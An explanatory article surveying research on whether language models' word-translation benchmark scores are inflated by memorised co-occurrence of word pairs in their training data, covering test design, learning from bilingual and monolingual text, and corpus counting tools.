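# Co-occurrence shortcuts in word-translation benchmarks

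## What word-translation tests measure and what a co-occurrence shortcut is

A word-translation test checks whether a language model can translate a single word into another language. For instance, a researcher gives the model the English word "beef" and looks for 牛肉, the Chinese translation, in its output. Such tests help researchers compile dictionaries, compare models across many languages, and study how a model connects one language with another.

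Language models learn from text in which some words appear near their translations far more often than others do. Bilingual menus, for example, print "beef" beside 牛肉. If a model answers from that association alone, a high score on pairs that often appear together is poor evidence of how well it translates pairs that rarely do. The idea that models do this often enough to inflate their scores is a hypothesis.

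### A test item and its marking

*Semantic Pivots Enable Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical prompt. It starts with an instruction to translate words from English to Chinese, followed by five solved examples, including "awareness" with 意识 and "algorithm" with 算法. It ends with the English word "beef" and the label "Chinese:", and the model's continuation is its answer. The examples show the format but contain no information about beef. When He and colleagues left them out, models followed the format poorly.

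The prompt is a list with a gap at the end, and it works because these models learn to continue text. During pretraining, a model processes a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to better predict what comes next. It handles text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, so a long or unusual word may take several. Pretraining yields a base model, which has had no further training in following instructions. Some developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model from successive moments in pretraining. The prompt suits both base models and checkpoints, since filling the gap only requires continuing the text.

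Researchers score the answers in different ways. *Copy First, Translate Later* (Körner, Matveev et al., 2026) compares the output with a list of accepted translations, ignoring capitalization, so both "tanzen" (to dance) and "Tanz" (a dance) count as German for "dance". *ChiKhaPo* (Chang and Bafna, 2025), a vocabulary benchmark, also accepts other inflected forms and correct words inside a longer reply. He et al. don't use the output. They take the probability the model gives the listed translation, 牛肉, and subtract the average probability it gives 牛肉 when each of nine other words, called distractors, replaces "beef" in the prompt. Two models that both fail to produce 牛肉 can therefore get different scores.

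### Why single words

A single word is easier to mark than a sentence, which may have dozens of good translations, but it can still be hard to mark fairly. In *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026), the answer key listed "wife" for the French "femme", so the model's answer, "woman", counted as an error although it is an ordinary translation of the word.

Testing single words also lets researchers compare weak models. Standard measures of sentence translation match the output against a reference text, so a model that can barely write the target language scores near zero. A study by He and colleagues followed the checkpoints of OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, and found that their word score rose more visibly than a sentence-level measure, especially for weak language pairs such as Japanese and French. For studying co-occurrence, the most important advantage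 of single words is that researchers can search a training corpus for them. The exact sentence from a translation test may appear nowhere in the corpus, but a search tool can count the documents that contain both "beef" and 牛肉.

Earlier studies of language models' internal translation mechanisms also stayed at the level of words for a practical reason, which *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) identifies as the size of the models. That paper studies whole sentences and finds that separate small sets of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, handle choosing the target language and preserving meaning. A word test requires both, but it leaves out word order, grammar and most of the choosing between senses.

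### Who uses these tests

The oldest use of word-translation tests is in bilingual lexicon induction, the automatic building of a dictionary. Li, Korhonen and Vulić (2023), in *On Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Large Language Models*, use the term as a synonym for word translation. Earlier systems represented each word as a list of numbers computed from text, mapped the numbers for two languages into a shared space, and took the nearest foreign word as the translation. Li and colleagues prompted language models instead and set new records for many language pairs.

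A system can get word translations right with no access to meaning. Litschko, Plank and Frassinelli (2026), in *Resource-Lean Lexicon Induction for German Dialects*, trained a small statistical classifier to judge whether a German word and a Bavarian word are translations of each other, using only similarities of spelling and sound. It scored 0.585 on F1, which combines the share of accepted pairs that are right with the share of right pairs that are accepted. The large language model Mistral-123b scored 0.555. The set-up favoured the classifier, since the candidates for each German word were its closest neighbours in spelling.

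Lexical benchmarks use the same task to measure basic competence in languages that have few other tests. ChiKhaPo covers word translation in more than 2,700 languages. Chang and Bafna compared its scores with sentence translation quality where both were available, and found correlations of 0.873 for translation into English and 0.769 for translation out of it. They conclude that word translation can serve as an easy proxy where no parallel text (text with the same content in two languages) exists. Readers will then rely on the score more than they would on a vocabulary quiz, because they will take it as evidence about material that nobody tested.

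The third use is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. For *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner and colleagues trained a model on nine languages and saved 200 checkpoints during training. The finished model translated 32.1% of the test words correctly. Early in training, the model's correct translations came from token overlap, where a word and its translation share pieces that the model can copy. The model did not begin to translate words without this overlap until it had trained on about 11 billion tokens.

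### The shortcut and the other routes to a right answer

The co-occurrence count of a translation pair is how many times, or in how many documents, both words appear together within a stated unit of text. A model uses a co-occurrence shortcut when it answers a translation item from a learned association between two word forms, in a way that fails for pairs that seldom appear together. A model may have a strong association between "beef" and 牛肉, but if it does equally well on pairs with low counts, it isn't relying on a shortcut. Detecting a shortcut therefore requires comparing the model's performance on pairs with high and low counts, since a single right answer can't reveal one.

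The term "co-occurrence shortcut" can be confused with "co-occurrence behaviour", which He and colleagues use for a pattern in a model's internal processing. They contrast this pattern, also called direct behaviour, with one that passes through a related third word. They classify items by how the model processes them, not by whether it gets them right.

Leaving copying aside, a model can reach a right answer by at least three routes.

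The simplest shortcut is a memorised word pair. The model has processed "beef" and 牛肉 together so often that it associates one with the other, much as "salt" is associated with "pepper". It can do this without using any knowledge of cattle or cooking.

A looser shortcut is association by topic. A model that has learned only that a foreign word appears in texts about wild animals may translate it as "lion" and be right, because lions are common in such texts. Mistakes reveal this shortcut more clearly than correct answers do. *Alligators All Around* (Nielsen, Caswell and colleagues, 2025) describes translation systems for languages with little training data that turn "lion" into "alligator" and "orange" into "purple".

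Most people think of translation as going through meaning, where the model works out what the source word means and then finds the word for it in the target language. *When Meanings Meet* demonstrates this directly. Körner and colleagues asked a model to translate "seelik", the Estonian for "skirt", into French. While the model worked, they overwrote part of its internal state with an average taken from prompts in which it was translating the word for "mill" from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. The model could then answer "moulin", French for "mill". Those prompts included neither Estonian nor French, so the researchers had transferred something like the concept itself rather than a Spanish–English or Polish–Russian word pair.

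The routes lead to different expectations once a test goes beyond common, unambiguous words.

| Route | Pairs that seldom appear together | Ambiguous words | Words in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised pair | Fails | Gives the partner that most often appeared with the word | Gives the same answer in every sentence |
| Association by topic | Lands in the right field, often on the wrong word | Leans to the sense whose topic fills more of the training text | Follows the topic of the sentence but confuses neighbours within it |
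| Mapping through meaning | Succeeds if the model has learned each word in its own language | Can give a different translation for each sense | Gives the translation that fits the sentence |

The column on pairs that rarely appear together assumes that each word is common on its own. If one of the words is rare, the model may never have learned what it means, in which case translating by meaning fails too. A low score on rare words therefore doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut.

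Ambiguous words are a weaker test than they seem when they appear without context. The French "avocat" can mean either "lawyer" or "avocado", and there is no way to tell which is meant from the word alone. In *When Meanings Meet*, the overwriting technique changed the model's answer from "avocado" to "attorney", which happened to match the answer key. Körner and colleagues attribute this to averaging over many languages, which removes an ambiguity specific to French and leaves the sense that the languages share. They count such cases as a change in behaviour and not as better translation, although the score goes up.

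In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) put 150 Mandarin nouns into sentences that suited them and sentences that did not, such as a remark about ripeness with "programmer" as its subject. Across nine models, the usual translation appeared in 85.56% of answers when the sentence fitted and 71.00% when it did not, and the rate fell in every model. A fixed word-to-word lookup would have produced no drop, but the drop doesn't show what the models did instead. The topic of ripeness alone may make fruit words more likely, but a careful human translator might also suspect a misprint. The 71.00% rate is not evidence of memorised word pairs either, because "programmer" still has its usual meaning in an absurd sentence.

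Wu and colleagues then gave the models new definitions, such as that the word for "programmer" now means "apple". The models adopted the new meaning in 70.92% of answers for frequent Mandarin words and 78.97% for infrequent ones. They were less likely to adopt it for frequent words, as one would expect if repetition strengthens the link between a word and its usual translation. But frequency here means how often the Mandarin word appears at all (its marginal frequency), not how often it appears with its English equivalent. The difference could therefore come from either a well-learned meaning or a well-learned word pair.

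Some evidence that models translate through meaning comes from comparing whole languages. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) predicted the quality of sentence translation between two languages from a model's scores on a general-knowledge test in each language separately. For Llama-3.1-8B, these scores accounted for 73.9% of the variation between language pairs. Adding a term for the combination of the two languages raised this to only 74.1%. We would expect this result if the model converts one language into a shared representation of meaning and produces the other language from it. The result does not rule out shortcuts, because a model that handles most words through meaning but has also memorised some word pairs could produce much the same averages.

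Brinton and colleagues also limit their hypothesis to how a trained model translates. They allow that a model may need parallel text in pretraining to learn shared meanings. So a model may use the meaning route even for a word that often co-occurs with its translation in the pretraining text, since it may have learned the word from those co-occurrences.

### Whether a memorised pair counts as translation

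One can object that there is no shortcut here to worry about, because a large part of translating is knowing dictionary entries, such as 牛肉 for "beef". Translators have to memorise the Chinese word because they can't work out its sound or written form by thinking about cattle, and memorising vocabulary is a legitimate part of learning a language.

Some evidence supports the objection. *SLoW* (2025) presents a method for choosing which dictionary entries to add to a translation prompt. The method picks entries for the least frequent words, and adding these improved translation more than adding entries for frequent words did. Missing entries are therefore an obstacle to translating sentences, and a test of which entries a model has measures something useful.

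Whether it matters how a model finds its translations depends on what the score is used to claim. Two models might each translate 1,600 of 2,000 test words correctly, one from memorised pairs and the other through meaning. For both, 80% is a fair estimate of how well the model translates these words, or others drawn in the same way from the same dictionary. But the models differ in their general ability to translate words from one language to another. On new pairs whose words are each common but rarely appear together, the model with the memorised pairs fails, while the other does about as well as before.

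The comparison with a student's vocabulary list is also limited, because a student who learns 牛肉 attaches it to a meaning they already understand. They can then use it in a sentence, or recognise it as the equivalent of the French "bœuf" without having seen the two words together. With nine languages, a model that links each word to a shared meaning needs nine links per concept. A model that stores only pairs needs 36, and it has to learn each one from text that contains both languages. There is plenty of such text for English and Chinese, but probably almost none for most pairs of languages in ChiKhaPo.

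Models may depend on stored pairs more for some tasks than for others. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) measured memorisation as the correlation between the probabilities a model assigns to its answers and the counts of matching phrase pairs in its training text. The correlation was strongest for trivia questions and too weak to be significant for sentence translation. Translating an isolated word into a one-word answer seems more like answering a trivia question than translating a sentence, so the weak correlation for sentences may not hold for word tests.

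## How models learn word pairs, with and without seeing them together

A language model learns a word pair most directly from text that contains both words, such as a menu with "beef" beside 牛肉. It can also learn the pair from separate texts in the two languages, because a word and its translation tend to appear in similar contexts. A model that learns a pair this way may translate it correctly even if the two words seldom appear together.

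### One training step on a bilingual menu

During pretraining, a model processes text in sequences of fixed length, often 2,048 tokens. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training reduces the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If 牛肉 (treated here as one token) follows "beef" and the model gave it a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6. At 50%, the loss is 0.7.

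The model computes a raw score for each token. To turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one, it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of these values over all tokens. The change in scores that lowers the loss fastest raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to its probability. The change is therefore larger when the correct token was less expected.

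Suppose training could change the scores directly by exactly these amounts, and the other 99% of the probability were spread thinly across thousands of tokens. One encounter with "beef 牛肉" would raise the probability of 牛肉 from 1% to 2.6%, and five encounters would raise it to about 46%. Real training takes much smaller steps and changes numbers that all words share, so it may need many more encounters.

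The same rule also lowers the probability of 牛肉 each time "stew" follows "beef". A model that could use only the previous word would give 牛肉 a probability equal to the share of occurrences of "beef" that are immediately followed by 牛肉, which is close to zero. Language models do better because they use the whole sequence so far. The menu lists "pork 猪肉" and "fish 鱼" before "beef", and the model can learn to expect Chinese only in that kind of setting. A test prompt with five solved examples has the same layout, so what the model learned from menus also applies there.

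The two words can be far apart. Attention heads can carry information from "beef" to a later position where the model has to predict 牛肉, so a translation two paragraphs later can also strengthen the link. But both words must be in the same training sequence, since otherwise no single step connects them. A menu that lists the English first gives the model direct practice in predicting Chinese from English, but direct practice in the reverse direction requires text where the Chinese comes first.

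How much a model learns from seeing two words together depends on what else in the text could have predicted the second word. In a translated sentence, the original is by far the best clue to which noun comes next, so much of the model's adjustment strengthens the link between "beef" and 牛肉. A blog about Sichuan cooking may switch between English and Chinese without translating anything. Its topic already makes food words likely, so an earlier mention of beef adds little. An English news story about beef tariffs might appear alongside an unrelated Chinese advertisement for noodles with 牛肉, and the story is almost no help in predicting the advertisement. Each of these three documents adds one to a document-level co-occurrence count.

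### Translated text in ordinary training data

Google did not deliberately include translation examples in the training data of PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, yet PaLM could translate. To explain this, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, searched PaLM's 780 billion tokens of training text for passages that combined English with one of 44 other languages. About 1.4% of the training passages were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence together with its translation. These passages yielded more than 30 million translated sentence pairs.

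They also read 100 of the English–French passages. Only 20 contained translations. Another 20 had more loosely related content, such as a summary or paraphrase, and 10 were conversations that switched between languages. In 21, the second language appeared only in names or bibliography entries, and in 24 the content in the two languages was unrelated. The remaining 5 were detection errors. About four in five of the passages that a program had correctly identified as bilingual therefore did not contain a translation.

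To find out how much the translations mattered, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM, replacing the passages that contained translated sentences with other bilingual text. They measured the effect with BLEU, which scores the overlap in words and short phrases between a model's output and a reference translation from 0 to 100. For translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no example translations in the prompt, a 1-billion-parameter model's score fell from 12.5 to 5.1, while an 8-billion-parameter model's fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. Larger models seem to depend less on translations in their training data, although two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

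The translations in PaLM's data may have taught it the format of the task as well as vocabulary. Briakou and colleagues found that a label such as "French:" was one of the most common ways of introducing a translation in the training text, and researchers use the same kind of label in their prompts.

Their search compared whole sentences, so it could not find a translated word inside an otherwise English sentence. The models trained "without translations" were therefore still trained on many short glosses, such as a Chinese name in brackets after its English equivalent. In *The Reasonableness Behind Unreasonable Translation Capability of Large Language Model*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2024) set out to measure what those glosses contribute.

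They worked with the English and Chinese parts of mC4, a large public web corpus. A program found stretches of English in Chinese documents, translated them into Chinese and compared the translations with the neighbouring lines. It did the same for Chinese in English documents. If a stretch had at least five words and its translation clearly matched the neighbouring text, the program labelled the passage sentence-aligned. It labelled passages with a weaker match word-aligned, such as an English report that mentions "Beijing News (新京报)", and those with no match code-switched.

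Fu and colleagues then continued training BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, on each kind of text. Web text already contains some of all three kinds, so they also trained a copy on a random sample of web text with the same size and language balance. The scores below are for the 560-million-parameter version, given five solved examples. They come from COMET, a trained model that rates translation quality, and higher is better.

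| Additional training text | Chinese to English | Matched random sample | English to Chinese | Matched random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.55 | – | 67.88 | – |
| Sentence-aligned | 61.57 | 55.26 | 69.98 | 63.71 |
| Word-aligned | 60.77 | 57.47 | 72.47 | 68.23 |
| Code-switched | 59.22 | 57.95 | 69.35 | 69.26 |

Models trained on word-aligned text scored within a point of those trained on sentence-aligned text when translating into English, and 2.5 points higher when translating into Chinese. Fu and colleagues suggest this is one reason PaLM-like models can still translate after researchers remove translated sentences from the training data.

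Word-aligned text compares less favourably when judged by its gains over the random samples, which were 3.3 and 4.2 points, against 6.3 points in both directions for sentence-aligned text. There was also about three times as much word-aligned text, with 1.16 million training sequences against 356,000, and Fu and colleagues suggest that this may explain its strong results. A model probably learns more from a sequence of translated sentences than from one with a few glosses, but glosses are so much more common that they may contribute as much overall. Code-switched text was the most plentiful, at 1.9 million sequences, and it gained 1.3 points over its random sample into English and 0.1 into Chinese.

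The pattern was less clear for the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM. None of the extra text improved on the original model's score of 80.34 for English to Chinese with five examples. Into English, code-switched text beat its random sample by 2.0 points, while word-aligned text beat its own by only 1.6. BLOOM had already been trained on all these kinds of text, so a little more of one kind may not have changed it much. A cleaner test has to control the training data from the start.

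### Removing bilingual documents and restoring them

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, training twelve models from scratch with 1.35 billion parameters each. Every model learned English and either German, Spanish or French from a corpus with 60 billion tokens per language.

For each language pair, they prepared four corpora. The first was ordinary web text, including its bilingual documents. The second was the same text without those documents, which made up about 2% of it. The third added back only the parallel documents, and the fourth only the code-switched ones. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, had classified 14% of the bilingual documents as parallel, 72% as code-switched and 14% as miscellaneous, meaning the languages had no meaningful connection.

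The table gives BLEU scores with five solved examples in the prompt.

| Direction | All documents | No bilingual documents | Parallel restored | Code-switched restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
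| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| Average as published | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

The last three published averages are a little lower than the means of the six rows, which are 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8. The conclusion is the same with either set. Removing the bilingual documents cut the score by more than half, and restoring the parallel ones, about 0.3% of the corpus, brought most of it back. Restoring five times as many code-switched documents raised the score much less.

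Shao and colleagues describe the contribution of code-switched text as minimal. That fits German, where it made almost no difference, better than Spanish and French, where it added between 3.4 and 7.7 points, or a quarter to three-fifths of what the models had lost. The paper does not explain the difference. The sorting may have missed stray translations in some of the code-switched documents, perhaps more of them in Spanish and French, but nobody has checked.

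The team also counts more than translated prose as parallel text. Among the largest English–French sources, the parallel documents came from doctoral theses with abstracts in both languages, Airbnb listings and, in about 15% of cases, online dictionaries. A dictionary page closely resembles a list of the test items in a word-translation benchmark, so restoring parallel text restored some word pairs in their most explicit form.

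#### Lost vocabulary and wrong-language answers

Some of the drop in BLEU comes from models answering in the wrong language rather than from lost vocabulary. Shao and colleagues sampled 1,000 English-to-German outputs and found that the model trained without bilingual documents answered in German only 43.6% of the time. Most of its other outputs repeated the English. The model trained on everything answered in German 86.6% of the time. Restoring parallel text raised the first model's rate to 89.7%, while restoring code-switched text raised it only to 45.2%.

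A model that answers in English when asked for German scores close to zero, regardless of what it knows about German words. Similarly, in a word test, a model could have learned the link between "dog" and "Hund" and still fail because it had never learned that a label such as "German:" means it should switch languages.

But vocabulary was also worse without bilingual documents. On outputs in German, the model trained without them scored 7.70 and the model trained with all documents scored 17.4. (A caption in the paper gives 18.5 and 25.1 for what seems to be the same comparison, which would make the gap smaller.) The mistakes also look like those of a model that translates by topic. For "He's a hero to his kids and his wife", the model without bilingual documents wrote "Familie" (family) where the other model correctly wrote "Kinder" (kids).

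To examine how the models represent words, separately from how they answer, Shao and colleagues took 2,000 word pairs from MUSE, a collection of bilingual dictionaries. For each word, they checked whether its translation had the most similar internal representation. At layer 12 of 24, it did for 68.7% of words in the model trained on all documents and 55.1% in the model trained without bilingual ones. The gap was wider at layer 6, where the share fell from 40.7% to 19.7%. When the same test used whole sentences, the share at layer 12 fell only from 93.7% to 92.5%.

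This measures whether a model has similar representations for two words, and it may fail to produce a translation even when the representations are similar. Still, the 55.1% is surprisingly high for a model trained without bilingual documents. Token overlap may explain part of it, since English shares many spellings with German, Spanish and French.

The filtering probably also missed some individual translated words. The first filter judged the language of each sentence and did not flag documents with only about 1–2% of their text in the second language. A single French word in brackets in a long English article, the kind of gloss that Fu and colleagues found so useful, would usually have survived it. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Shao and colleagues removed documents with a substantial mixture of languages, and their remaining text may have contained much of what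 Fu and colleagues call word-aligned.

#### Why a raw count is a poor guide

Given these results, a raw count of joint appearances is a poor measure of how much training a model has had in linking two words. Code-switched documents outnumber parallel ones about five to one but contribute far less to translation. If every bilingual document were equally likely to contain "beef" and 牛肉, six out of seven joint appearances would come from documents that don't translate anything. The real proportion must be lower, because a translation of a text about beef will nearly always contain both words. Still, if two pairs each had a count of 500, one mostly from dictionaries and travel listings and the other from Pinterest captions, a model would probably translate the first much better.

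A model may rely on memorised word pairs even when co-occurrence counts are only weakly related to its scores, because the counts may include too many documents from which it learned nothing. A strong relationship is also hard to interpret, because a model learns from parallel text to answer in the right language as well as which word to use.

### Adding foreign words on purpose

Some teams have inserted foreign words into training text instead of removing them. Sedova, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions*, did this using only a dictionary. Their method, LINK, replaces words in English text with their translations. "Combine the lamb with the onion mixture" becomes "Kombinieren der Lamm mit der Zwiebel mixture". The grammar is wrong, and so are some of the words. In the same recipe, "cinnamon" becomes "Zimtbaum",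 the cinnamon tree. Sedova and colleagues accept such errors because they want the two languages to appear together, which doesn't require good sentences.

Sedova and colleagues tested LINK on 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on plenty of English but only around 340 million tokens of another language. Average accuracy on questions in that other language rose from 43.5% to 44.5% in German, 44.5% to 45.2% in French, 47.8% to 49.0% in Chinese and 38.4% to 39.6% in Hindi. English accuracy fell, for instance from 57.0% to 53.6% in the French experiment. Swapping words only in scientific text avoided most of this loss and kept much of the gain, except in Hindi. Larger dictionaries helped more than smaller ones. The questions tested general knowledge and reasoning, not translation.

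Unlike the menu, a recipe altered by LINK contains "Zwiebel" but no longer contains "onion". The program was set to replace 70% of the words in each treated text, but the dictionary covered so few of them that it often replaced every word it could. The model therefore gets little direct practice in predicting "Zwiebel" from "onion". It processes "Zwiebel" where "onion" normally appears, near "mixture" and "oregano", and may come to represent the two words similarly. A search for documents containing both words would miss most of this text, so a co-occurrence count can understate a model's practice as well as overstate it.

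Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two arrangements in *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of English and 600 million of Chinese. They use "code-switching" to mean any mixture of languages, including translations, so their results cover more than what Shao and colleagues mean by the term.

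Replacing all the mixed documents with unmixed ones made the model much worse at predicting Chinese text. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, rose from 40.5 to 66.0. A score for how well its English and Chinese representations line up fell from 0.66 to 0.43. The missing English words may not explain all of this. About half of the Chinese documents contained some English, often names such as "Microsoft" or technical terms, so removing those documents may also have removed much of the Chinese text on technology and science.

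They then put back one kind of mixture at a time. In English documents, Chinese glosses in brackets lowered the perplexity from 66.0 to about 60.3, while Chinese words that replaced English ones lowered it to about 57.5. Whole sentences followed by their translations helped least, at about 65.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may pay less attention to a Chinese word when the text has already given the same concept in English.

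The two studies measured different abilities, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that parallel text matters most. Wang and colleagues measured how well the model handled Chinese, and Shao and colleagues measured translation. A model may need explicit pairs to translate accurately, while its general understanding may benefit more from words that appear in each other's place.

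Wang and colleagues also produced mixed text artificially, using other language models to translate. Adding 100 million Chinese tokens of this text improved accuracy on Chinese questions about as much as adding 2 billion tokens of ordinary Chinese text (43.1% against 43.0%). They also tested translation after training two of their models further on parallel text. The model previously trained on 2 billion tokens of artificial mixtures scored 21.81 BLEU from English to Chinese, and the one previously trained on the same amount of additional ordinary Chinese scored 18.37. Part of that advantage may come from the models that produced the mixtures, which could already translate.

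Other results on adding mixed-language text are uneven. In *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English, Dutch and Chinese text with artificial switches between languages. The models came to represent parallel sentences more similarly, especially in languages with different scripts, and the effect lasted through later training on unmixed text. But in *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026), mixed text helped with English and Dutch but made models worse at finding the translation of a sentence for English and Chinese. *A Two-Way Street* (2026), a survey of research on mixed-language text, reports mostly gains from such pretraining and cites the work of Shao and colleagues as contrary evidence.

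There is clearer evidence that putting whole translations together helps. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained first on documents joined to their translations in the same sequence, and then on ordinary text. With the same training budget, they did better at both translation and general language understanding than models trained only on ordinary text. We would expect this if a model can link two words directly only when both are in the sequence it is processing.

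### Learning from each language separately

A model can also learn a word pair when the two words never appear in the same text. In *Identifying Word Translations in Non-Parallel Texts* (1995), Rapp proposed that words which often appear together in one language have translations that often appear together in the other. English texts that contain "sky" tend to contain "blue", and German texts that contain "Himmel" tend to contain "blau". With enough such patterns, a model should be able to match the two vocabularies without any bilingual text.

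Rapp illustrated the idea with six words. In English, blue goes with sky and green, green also goes with plant, and school goes with teacher. The German words form the same pattern, so one can rearrange them until the two patterns match and then read off the translations. With only these six words, the patterns match in four ways, because school and teacher can trade places, and so can blue and green if sky and plant do too. Using a larger vocabulary, and measuring how strongly words are associated rather than only whether they are, leaves fewer equally good matches.

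For a realistic test, Rapp took 100 common English words and their German translations and counted how often the words in each language appeared together. The texts contained 33 million words of English and 46 million words of German, with no known translations between them. Two words counted as appearing together if at most 11 other words stood between them. Rapp started with the German words in the same order as their English translations, moved some to wrong positions and measured how much the English and German co-occurrence patterns differed. On average, the difference grew steadily with the number of misplaced words. However, some largely wrong orders still fitted quite well, and Rapp did not yet have a method for finding the correct one. The experiment showed that co-occurrence patterns contain information about which words are translations of each other, but it did not measure translation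 accuracy.

Nearly thirty years later, Sida Wang turned the idea into a working method in *Accessing Higher Dimensions for Unsupervised Word Translation* (2023). The method counts, within each language, how often each of the 5,000 most common words appears near each of the others, which gives every word a profile of strong and weak associations. It first compares only the shapes of these profiles, ignoring which words the associations are with, to get a rough list of matches. It then uses those matches to compare the associations word by word. If "sky" already matches "Himmel", a word strongly associated with "sky" should match one strongly associated with "Himmel". The method repeats this step with each new set of matches until they stop improving.

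The method uses no dictionary and ignores spelling. Wang even removed all Latin letters from the Chinese text. The table shows how much text the method needed in each language before its first choice was right for half of the test words.

| English text | Other text | Amount needed for 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Spanish Wikipedia | 20 MB |
| Wikipedia | Chinese Wikipedia | 50 MB |
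| Wikipedia | German Wikipedia | 70 MB |
| European Parliament | Hungarian, European Parliament | 20 MB |
| European Parliament | Finnish, European Parliament | 80 MB |
| Wikipedia | Spanish news | 70 MB |
| News | Chinese Wikipedia | 800 MB |
| Wikipedia | Hungarian, European Parliament | Not reached |

Twenty megabytes is less than 4 million words, a tiny fraction of what a language model trains on. With all the available parliamentary text, accuracy for English and Hungarian reached about 75%. That is a favourable case, because the proceedings were translated from one language into the other. Wang shuffled the text so that the method could not use sentence alignment, but the two sides still discuss the same subjects in the same proportions. When the subjects differed, the method needed much more text or failed. It also dealt only with common words, which have plenty of neighbours to count.

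A translation can therefore be found even when the two words never occur together, at least for common words that people use in similar contexts in both languages. This doesn't show that language models learn words this way. They don't run Wang's matching procedure, but they learn to predict words from their neighbours and use the same internal numbers for every language. The model that Shao and colleagues trained without bilingual documents may have learned many of its word matches this way, but shared spellings and leftover glosses could also explain some of them.

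Fu and colleagues filtered more strictly, using two languages that share almost no spellings. They deleted nearly all English from the Chinese part of their corpus and all Chinese characters from the English part, then trained a 560-million-parameter model from scratch. It was too weak to write readable translations, so they measured its perplexity on correct ones. Perplexity was 242.68 for Chinese sentences alone and fell to 179.54 when the English original and five solved examples came first, so the English must have helped somewhat. In the other direction, the original made prediction harder, and perplexity rose from 66.13 to 81.87.

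The two halves of the corpus still shared digits and symbols. Fu and colleagues suspected that these served as anchors. If "7" means the same in both languages, the words around it provide a first hint about which English and Chinese words correspond. They replaced every digit with a word in the language of the text and trained the model again. The benefit disappeared: perplexity was 410.69 with training on the Chinese alone and 432.36 with training on the English first. It also disappeared when they kept the digits but gave each language its own set of layers.

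The anchor explanation is plausible, but a simpler one is that the model was copying numbers. News sentences are full of dates and amounts, and a model that copies "2021" from the English sentence can predict the Chinese one more easily without having learned any word pairs. Replacing the digits would remove that advantage too. The replacement also made the model worse at Chinese in general, which complicates the comparison. On the other hand, the model was small and had little training, and the benefit from the English appeared only at the last of three measurements, after 10,000 steps, so a longer run might have produced a larger benefit.

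## How co-occurrence is counted in a training corpus

To count how often "beef" and 牛肉 appear together, a researcher must decide which text to search, which forms of each word to accept, how close together the words must be, and how to make the results comparable across word pairs. He et al. counted the documents in Dolma, the public training corpus of the OLMo models, that contain both a word and its listed translation. Körner et al. counted only cases where the two words were within 150 characters of each other. Whether a pair looks common or rare can depend on which method is used.

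### Searching trillions of words

Dolma 1.7 has 3.4 billion documents and 2.6 trillion tokens, so reading all of it for each word pair would take far too long. Search tools avoid this by indexing the corpus in advance.

He and colleagues used WIMBD, a set of tools built on the search engine Elasticsearch and introduced in *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023). Elasticsearch keeps an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. To find documents with both "beef" and 牛肉, it selects those that are on both lists. The count is the number of these documents, so a page that mentions beef forty times counts once. WIMBD can also retrieve the documents, so researchers can check what they contain.

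He and colleagues also used infini-gram, which counts occurrences instead of documents. Liu, Min and colleagues describe it in *Infini-gram* (2024). It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. For the string "banana", the sorted entries are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Both occurrences of "an" are in adjacent entries, "ana" and "anana". To count a phrase, the program finds the first and last matching entries by repeatedly halving the list. A list of 1.4 trillion entries needs about 40 halvings, and Liu and colleagues report an average of less than 20 milliseconds per count, however long the phrase.

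Infini-gram's counts are less precise for two words that appear together. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the documentation of its public search service, the words can be up to 100 tokens apart by default, and users can raise this limit to 1,000. If one of the words has more than 50,000 matches, the service estimates the joint count from a random sample of 50,000 documents. Users can raise this limit to 500,000. The documentation warns that sampling can produce a count of zero even for simple words such as "birds" and "oil".

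These false zeros are most likely for pairs that seldom appear together, which matter most for detecting a shortcut. Suppose 10 million documents contain an English word and 100 of them also contain its translation. A sample of 50,000 of these documents includes an average of 0.5 documents with both words, and about 61% of such samples include none. With a sample of 500,000, the chance of a false zero falls below 1%.

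Newer tools cover more text but are not always better for counting co-occurrence. The service described in infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* covers seven monthly web crawls from January to July 2025, each with more than 2.3 billion documents. It accepts only one string at a time, so it can supply the frequency of each word but not joint counts. To get those, a researcher would have to retrieve the documents that contain the rarer word and search them for the other. Infini-News searches news text in a similar way and can limit the search to particular crawl years, including 2026.

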